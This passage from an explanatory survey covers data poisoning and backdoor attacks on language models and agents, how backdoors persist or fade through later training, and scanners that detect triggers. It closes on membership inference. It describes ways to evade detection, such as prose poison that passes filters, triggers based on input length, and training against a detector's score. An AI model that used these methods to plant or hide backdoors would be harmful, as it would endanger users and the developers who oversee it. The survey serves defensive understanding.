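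The attack might need fewer than 250 poisoned documents, since the study tested no number between 100 and 250. Charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The number needed was also only roughly constant across model sizes. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400–500 in the others, even though poisoned documents made up a larger share of the smallest model's training data. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes mostly overlapped.

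Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have made up for the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the two effects. Among models of the same size, a fourfold difference in clean data hardly changed how many poisoned documents the model had to see before the attack worked.

### Repeated updates and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on.

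Packing poisoned examples more densely made each one less effective. Training processes examples in batches, here of 1,024, and each batch produces one update to the weights. If half of each batch is poisoned, 1,024 poisoned examples affect only two updates, whereas at 10% they affect ten. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison to learn the behaviour. This hypothesis would also help explain why clean data makes so little difference, since clean batches come between the poisoned updates without replacing them. In a long pretraining run, 250 scattered documents would rarely share a batch, so almost every one would contribute to a separate update.

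The researchers then poisoned fine-tuning data, teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the number of examples in the set and k is the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, the attack needs about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 to succeed half the time, and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit as well.

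GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. In the language-switching test, the attack reached a success rate of 80% with 50–90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Making the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 16 times higher reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't be sure how many examples to plant.

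### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues also put the poison directly into the training set, so they didn't test whether it would get past a developer's filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

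A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more harmful behaviour is harder to plant. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. They designed the poisoned data to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it met a trigger. They gave each model 32 tries per test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if any try worked. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts in one run of the 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, it succeeded on 1.4%.

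Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in the smallest dose that worked for Souly and colleagues. The harder task may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because Hu and colleagues measured success after several stages of clean training, which can weaken planted behaviour. They also ran the lower doses only once each. Since all their models saw the same amount of text, the study can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

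The results do support the concern about larger models. With a different trigger and 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter model.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data can sometimes help an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular first name. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for prompts with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the first name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had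 no effect.

They think the clean lists help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model could associate German with either. Without clean lists, it mainly associates German with the task, which doesn't affect ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name or any link to German, so the name becomes the better clue. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the effect as

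strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to changing the original model. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is then about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. They chose these constants for illustration, so the similarity to the measured 0% and 72% is weak evidence for the explanation.

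The number of poisoned examples still matters in this experiment. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. At very low shares of poison, more clean data eventually weakened the effect again. Replacing all the clean lists with unrelated instructions removed the effect. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small models and did not test pretraining, so their findings don't refute the 250-document result. They do show that predicting the outcome requires knowing something about the other data as well as the number of poisoned examples.

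### Filtering, deduplication and provenance

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to remove almost all of the poisoned documents. If an attacker needs 250 documents and 2,500 reach the filter, it must catch more than 90% of them. If 25,000 reach it, it must catch more than 99%. Removing some clean text by mistake matters less. A filter that wrongly rejects 0.1% of 260 million documents discards 260,000, which a developer can probably spare, although people could not easily check them all.

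The main difficulty is recognising poison. Long stretches of gibberish are fairly easy to detect, but the most effective documents in the study by Hu and colleagues looked like ordinary technical writing and stated in plain prose what should happen when the trigger appeared. Their success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for fake conversations showing the behaviour, with the same trigger and model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues made poison that doesn't contain the target behaviour at all, so a filter that looks for the behaviour would miss it. Clarke and colleagues' results mean that a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

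Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but that about two-thirds of the claims planted to change a model's beliefs survived. Rewriting therefore seems more useful against strange text than against well-written false claims.

Deduplication did not affect whether comments survived in their test, because it removed only duplicates of whole documents, and two different pages can contain the same comment. Comparing shorter passages could catch copied comments, but an attacker can have a language model reword each one. Hu and colleagues generated their prose poison from 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which allow 500,000 combinations.

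Provenance records show where each text came from and when a crawler collected it, which the text itself may not show. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, filtering comments separately from the main text, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to find recent additions. They did not test these measures. A stored checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would reveal that a page had changed after someone bought its domain, but it would also flag ordinary updates.

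Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get text into the dataset, rather than by how much they could write, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. Developers also have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to a particular text. If they discover poison later, they can use provenance records to trace other documents from the same source. But deleting those documents doesn't change a model that has already trained on them, so the developer may have to retrain it from scratch.

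## Backdoors and their hidden triggers

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. An outsider can plant one with poisoned data, and someone who publishes a downloadable model can train one into it directly.

Developers usually train a model further after the stage when an attacker could access its data, so much of the danger depends on whether a backdoor survives that later training.

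### Three measures

Souly and colleagues judge a backdoor by three percentages, and an attacker wants all of them to be high:

- The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour.
- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally.

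One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so inputs that closely resembled the trigger activated the backdoor 7% of the time.

Many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random pieces of their triggers. A small Gemma model responded to a single token of its trigger about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Sensitivity showed no clear pattern by model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked, and that the trigger's position in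 the prompt hardly mattered.

A backdoor that also responds to inexact versions of its trigger helps defenders, because a user may set it off by accident and a tester needs to find only part of the trigger. Later training can remove this advantage. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the open model Pythia, its near-trigger accuracy (how often it behaved normally on inputs that only resembled the trigger) dropped, then recovered quickly during further training on clean text. The attack success rate fell much more slowly, so the backdoor became harder to notice while it still worked.

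### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Standard tests measure clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger), which a backdoor barely changes. In Hu and colleagues' study of command-line agents, the poisoned and unpoisoned versions of the underlying 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on five general tests. After all training, the poisoned agents wrote exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. A malware scanner doesn't detect the backdoor either, because the model file contains only numbers and no malicious code.

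Guessing the trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about four years to try them all.

Testing on real requests is also unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one request in a million. A test on 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, but a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive it about ten times daily.

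### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a string that almost never appears in normal text. It is unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input, either as a user or by placing it in something the model will read. A rare string also has high perplexity, so a filter can look for it, but such filters raise false alarms because real inputs also contain plenty of odd text.

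Hu and colleagues also tested an ordinary-text trigger: any file path containing a particular company's name. A user working on that company's machines will type such paths, so the attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger. Removing the paths from requests would make the agent useless for the job. The trigger worked about equally well on paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and on new ones (92.2% and 92.0% for the largest model after instruction tuning), so the model had learned the pattern rather than a list of strings.

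A trigger can also be a fact about the situation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers based on the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is split into pieces across a conversation, or is the act of fine-tuning the model.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger, with no special wording. A language model has to represent the position of each token to use word order, so training can link a behaviour to length. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on tasks such as sorting news stories into four topics, and poisoned some examples so that the model would always choose one topic at certain lengths. The trigger was a minimum length, a range or an exact number of tokens. Success rates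 were above 96% for each kind, against about 25% for a clean model, which sometimes chooses that topic anyway. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91%.

To find out what the models were responding to, they changed only the position numbers in stories of 30–60 tokens, which were too short to set off the backdoor. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate of the chosen topic from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The backdoor apparently depends on the distances between tokens, not on the number of tokens.

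A backdoor set for an exact length also fired some of the time at one token more or less, because neighbouring positions have similar representations. Adding 100 correctly labelled stories of the trigger length to the training data reduced the exact-length backdoor's success rate to 78%, while a minimum-length trigger still worked 95% of the time.

A minimum-length trigger can activate in normal use once a conversation grows long enough. Wen and colleagues demonstrated a model that then tries to send the conversation to an outside address, though they call this a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data.

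### A backdoor that survived clean training

Research on backdoor persistence grew rapidly after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to print a hostile sentence or write insecure code after a trigger. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made them harder to detect. They persisted most strongly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors directly through fine-tuning, the study did not show whether an outsider could plant one by publishing text on the web.

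Hu and colleagues tested that case by poisoning only the pretraining data. Their models, built on the Qwen3 design, then went through three stages of clean training: instruction tuning, preference training on safety examples, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the results after all three stages, with 0.1% of the pretraining data replaced by poison written as ordinary prose. Success means the agent wrote the attacker's download command. The ranges cover three training runs.

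| Model and trigger | Success in at least one of 32 samples | Success in a single sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ordinary text | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary text | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion, ordinary text | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The middle column is a share of prompts, and the last column is a share of all answers. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-sample figure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-sample figure is more relevant to a person who makes one request.

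The 32-sample figure also can't be calculated from the single-sample one. If every answer from the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same 10.9% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed 97.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.109)^32 = 0.975

The measured rate was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts and training runs, while other prompts almost never set off the backdoor.

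Instruction tuning strengthened the backdoor, raising the largest model's average 32-sample rate with the ordinary-text trigger from 30.2% to 92.0%. Before tuning, the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so clean tuning taught it the skills it needed to carry out the attack. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made little difference.

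Clean models never produced the attacker's command, even with a trigger in the prompt. On shell tasks without a trigger, the tuned models poisoned with prose produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. The two triggers were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The ordinary-text prompts asked the agent to set up software, where downloading a script is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads. Hu and colleagues also do not report testing the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path, which would have measured near-trigger accuracy.

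The number of poisoned documents also matters. Although 250 were enough to make models produce gibberish, the agent backdoor never worked in five smaller tests that used the same number.

### Stated rules and demonstrations

Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted with prose stating a rule about the trigger outlasted those planted with fake conversations demonstrating the behaviour, whichever trigger they used. With the rare string as the trigger, the rate in the largest model was 10.5% for the prose and 0.0% for the conversations.

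Hu and colleagues suggest that a fake conversation teaches the model a habit of responding, which thousands of clean conversations overwrite, while a stated rule works more like a fact. Clean tuning teaches the model how to use its tools but doesn't contradict that fact, so the model can still act on it in a new format.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The models trained on fake conversations scored 0.3% or less right after pretraining and never averaged above 4%, so there was no strong backdoor for clean tuning to erase. The models may have tied the behaviour to the conversation formats in the poisoned data. The researchers used 32 formats and left out the one the finished agent would use, since a real attacker wouldn't know it.

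### Clean training that switches backdoors off

Backdoors persisted much less in other experiments. After planting the switch to German in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the model on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much text. The speed of the decline also depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the batches, even though every version had started near 100%.

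Fine-tuning was more effective. Training Llama on clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate of a harmful-compliance backdoor close to zero within 100,000 examples. The researchers also imitated safety training for the German backdoor by teaching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

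Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested preference training on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. They then applied clean preference training using either DPO, which adjusts the model directly on pairs of accepted and rejected responses, or PPO, which trains a separate reward model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero at every model size.

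Poisoning the preference data as well brought the backdoor back. In the smallest model, poisoning the DPO data alone required 2% of the pairs to reach 100% success. When fine-tuning had already included about 22 poisoned examples, poisoning 1% or less of the pairs was enough for nearly the same result. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference data had little effect by itself but worked when combined with poisoned fine-tuning. A developer who tested either stage separately would therefore underestimate the risk.

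Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. The two-stage tests support this only indirectly, because poison was present at both stages, with no clean preference training in between. They show that two doses of poison reinforce each other, but not that a dormant backdoor remains after clean preference training. The conclusion is consistent with *LLM Forensics* (2026), which found that in models with a language-switching backdoor, the internal features that detected the trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the response. Training could in principle suppress the response and leave the detection intact.

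### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the later training opposed some backdoors and not others. Preference training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, the opposite of what Sanderson and colleagues had planted, and the English answers in the German experiment opposed that experiment's backdoor just as directly. The clean data used by Hu and colleagues contained nothing that contradicted a claim about one company's file paths. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining found the same split, with backdoors that produced gibberish surviving later training while those that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

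The amount of poison also differed greatly. A 0.1% share of the pretraining data used by Hu and colleagues is roughly 500,000 documents, while Sanderson and colleagues used 90 or fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples. Model size probably matters less. Success rose with size in the first study, but clean preference training worked on models twice as large as Hu and colleagues' largest.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. The rare-string backdoor fired in only 1.8% of single answers, so it would seem almost ineffective in most tests, but it succeeded on 10.5% of prompts over 32 samples. Backdoors reported as "near zero" elsewhere might also show up under repeated sampling.

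No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Until one does, developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, especially one whose behaviour the training data doesn't cover. More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input text and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. This method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

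### Scanning a model for its trigger

Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, including the triggers. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft gets a model to reproduce these examples and searches only that text for triggers. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

It starts by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and letting it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring. Finally, it puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

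- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate. Attention is the calculation that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones, and a backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the other text.
- The output becomes more predictable. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% and 1% split has 0.08.
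- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false positives. AI News reports that it was tested on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. False alarms would matter in a public collection where backdoors are rare. If 100 of 100,000 models had one, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 88 true alarms and 999 false ones. However, a developer can check an alarm quite easily by trying the recovered trigger on the model.

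The scanner was less reliable on backdoors that produce insecure code, probably because varied code shows a smaller drop in entropy than a fixed sentence. It rebuilt a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with such backdoors.

The scanner's larger limitation is that it looks for a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the series, and it would not have set off the backdoor. A length trigger also leaves no string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted in pretraining through half a million different documents.

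A defender can also try to detect when a backdoor becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activations to separate triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests. Defenders didn't need to know the trigger to use these classifiers, but an attacker who knew about one could train the backdoor to evade it.

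### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method finds triggers without running the suspect model, which is useful if running it might be dangerous. It requires the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions for comparison.

The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For every token in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens, and the rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the clean versions:

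standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

If a token scores 5 in the suspect model and averages 2 in the clean versions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard score is 6. The method's guess is the token with the highest standard score. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the guess was a token from the real trigger, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

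Khilar then attacked the method with full knowledge of how it works. One version poisoned the model without changing the layers that the method reads, then added other changes to those layers as camouflage. The method failed on all 16 models attacked this way. The backdoor still worked perfectly in all eight models camouflaged with random noise.

The other attack added the detector's own score to the training objective:

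total loss = ordinary poisoning loss + penalty × detector's score

Training then favoured weights that carried out the attack and kept the score low. The method found neither of two backdoors at any penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of these models, so combining the scores better might recover it, but an attacker could presumably train against that too.

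All the models had fewer than about a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. Finding the trigger also didn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions and don't cover an attacker who can only poison data. According to one theoretical argument, backdoors planted through data can always be reconstructed from the weights.

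To protect agents without having to find the trigger, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, limiting what the agent can access, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work against their backdoor because the attack always ends in a command that downloads and runs a program. They would help less against a coding agent that adds a security flaw to otherwise normal code.

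## Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a particular record, such as an email or a news article, and tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. Unlike poisoning and backdoor attacks, this does not change the model. Auditors use the same methods to check a model for privacy leaks and to find out whether its training data included copyrighted text or questions from a benchmark used to test it.

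Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. A referee picks a text, tosses a coin, and includes the text in the training data only if the coin lands heads. The attacker then gets the text and the finished model and guesses how the coin landed. Because the choice is random, the attacker cannot tell from the text alone whether it was included, so any success above chance must come from the model. Several well-known tests did not choose the included texts at random.

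### Calibrating the loss

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the simplest attack classifies a candidate text as a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. Predictable texts cause false positives. For example, a standard legal notice may have a lower loss than a diary entry even if only the diary entry was in the training data.

An attacker can correct for this with a reference model, a second model that learned from similar text without the candidate:

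score = loss under the target model − loss under the reference model

If the legal notice has a loss of 1.0 under both models, its score is 0. If the diary entry has a loss of 2.1 under the target model and 2.6 under the reference model, its score is −0.5, so it is more likely than the notice to be a member. Good reference models are hard to find because developers all collect text from the same web. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested several and found that most worked poorly. Simpler corrections divide the loss by the compressed size of the text or compare it with the average loss of slightly altered copies.

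Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, does not require a second model. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens, on the theory that an unseen text contains a few words the model gives a low probability, while a text from the training data does not. For example, a model might give eight of the ten tokens in each of two texts a probability of 0.5. The other two tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 in the training text, and 0.01 and 0.001 in the unseen one. The average log-probabilities over all ten tokens are −0.9 for the training text and −1.7 for the unseen one. Averaging only the two least likely tokens (K = 20) widens the gap considerably, to −2.0 and −5.8.

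*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data, because few of the tokens in such text are improbable. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score using the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which may not be available for closed commercial models.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

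All these attacks apply one threshold to every text. Setting the threshold separately for each text greatly improves the results, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). The best-known attack of this type is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. In its full form, the attacker:

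1. trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, so that about half of the models learn from the candidate;
2. records the candidate's loss under each of them;
3. fits one bell curve to the losses from models that saw the text and another to the losses from models that didn't;
4. computes the loss under the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

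Suppose the candidate's loss is typically 2.0 if it is a member and 2.4 if it isn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases, and the target model gives it a loss of 2.1. The height of a bell curve is proportional to e^(−d² / (2 × 0.2²)), where d is the distance from the average, so

member: e^(−0.1² / 0.08) = e^(−0.125) = 0.88

non-member: e^(−0.3² / 0.08) = e^(−1.125) = 0.32

likelihood ratio = e^(−0.125 + 1.125) = e ≈ 2.7

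The observed loss is 2.7 times as likely if the text is a member as if it is not. The probability that the text is a member also depends on the share of candidates that are members. If half of them are, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. If only 1 in 100 is, it rises from 1% to just under 3%.

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other use of the same measurement finds more members at a given rate of false alarms. This guarantee holds only if the curves are accurate, and estimating them takes many reference models. For a large language model, training even one can be too expensive.

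### True positives at a low false-positive rate

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of real members it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Average accuracy mixes the two and can hide serious leaks. Lecture slides from Northeastern University compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reveals anyone's membership with certainty.

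A highly accurate attack can also produce many false positives, which makes it less useful. With the two bell curves above, a threshold of 2.2 is right 84% of the time but wrongly labels 16% of non-members as members. To keep false positives to 0.1%, the attacker has to lower the threshold to 1.78, which identifies only 14% of members. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

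Many papers still report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The two bell curves have an AUC of 0.92, even though the attack would miss 86% of members at the strict threshold.

### Early successes and near-random results

Shi and colleagues built the WikiMIA test set from Wikipedia pages about events. The members are pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023, so the labels fit many models trained between those dates. Attacks did well on WikiMIA, with Min-K%++ reaching an AUC of 0.839. Other papers reported scores of around 0.8 on test sets that also used dates to separate members from non-members.

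Duan and colleagues ran a stricter test on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. The Pile's creators held back a test portion from the same sources. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources and tried five attacks, including the loss threshold, a reference model and Min-K%. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On Wikipedia text with the largest model, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.516 and the reference model 0.579.

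Researchers give two reasons why membership inference is difficult on large language models. First, developers usually train on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. In a separate set of models trained for one to 14 passes over the data (called epochs), attack success rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Second, unseen text often repeats training text. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the Pile, the training dataset. Overlap can't explain everything, though, because it was highest for GitHub code, where the attacks worked best.

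Duan and colleagues then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. The reference-model attack's AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 with the same model and members, apparently because the attack could tell old articles from new ones.

### Attacks that never query the model

If a text's date or topic reveals whether it was in the training data, an attacker doesn't need the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using "blind" attacks based only on the texts in eight published test sets. One attack checked whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023. On WikiMIA it found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. They trained another on 80% of the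 texts to recognise words typical of members and tested it on the rest. The table shows some of their best results.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book passages) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (older books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

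The blind attacks performed best on all eight datasets, including some whose makers had tried to remove such differences. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to one conference.

These results show that researchers can't use the test sets to distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects only dates and topics. The published attacks may still have detected membership. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training.

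### Strong attacks at scale

The attacks in Duan and colleagues' test were fairly weak, so a stronger one might have worked. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random samples of C4, a collection of web text, and attacked them with LiRA. Random sampling removed any difference in date or topic between members and non-members. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

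When models were trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, better than guessing but not by much. The AUC showed no steady trend with model size. LiRA did better when models were trained on each text more often. Its AUC against one model was 0.620 after a single pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total amount of training. Against another model, its AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

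Texts that a model saw late in training were easier to detect than those it saw early, and longer texts were often easier to detect than short ones. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. Retraining the model with the data in a different order could also change many of the predictions for individual texts.

Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for weaker attacks in the same setting. That seems reasonable for attacks that use only the loss, since a real attacker would rarely have 128 reference models trained on the right data. It is less certain for attacks that use the network's internals, or for much larger models. In one of their experiments, larger models leaked more when the amount of training data was fixed.

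### Attention patterns and the 2026 attacks

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) infers membership from a model's attention patterns, which requires white-box access. The attack records how these patterns change from one layer to the next, and how they shift when the attacker removes or replaces some tokens or adds other text at the start. A small neural network learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate membership. On the shortest WikiMIA texts, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and found 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

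The WikiMIA score is weak evidence that the attack detects membership, because a word-counting program scores nearly as high without using a model. Attention also depends on the words in a text, so a classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to distinguish old topics from new ones. Zaree and colleagues don't report a blind baseline that would rule this out.

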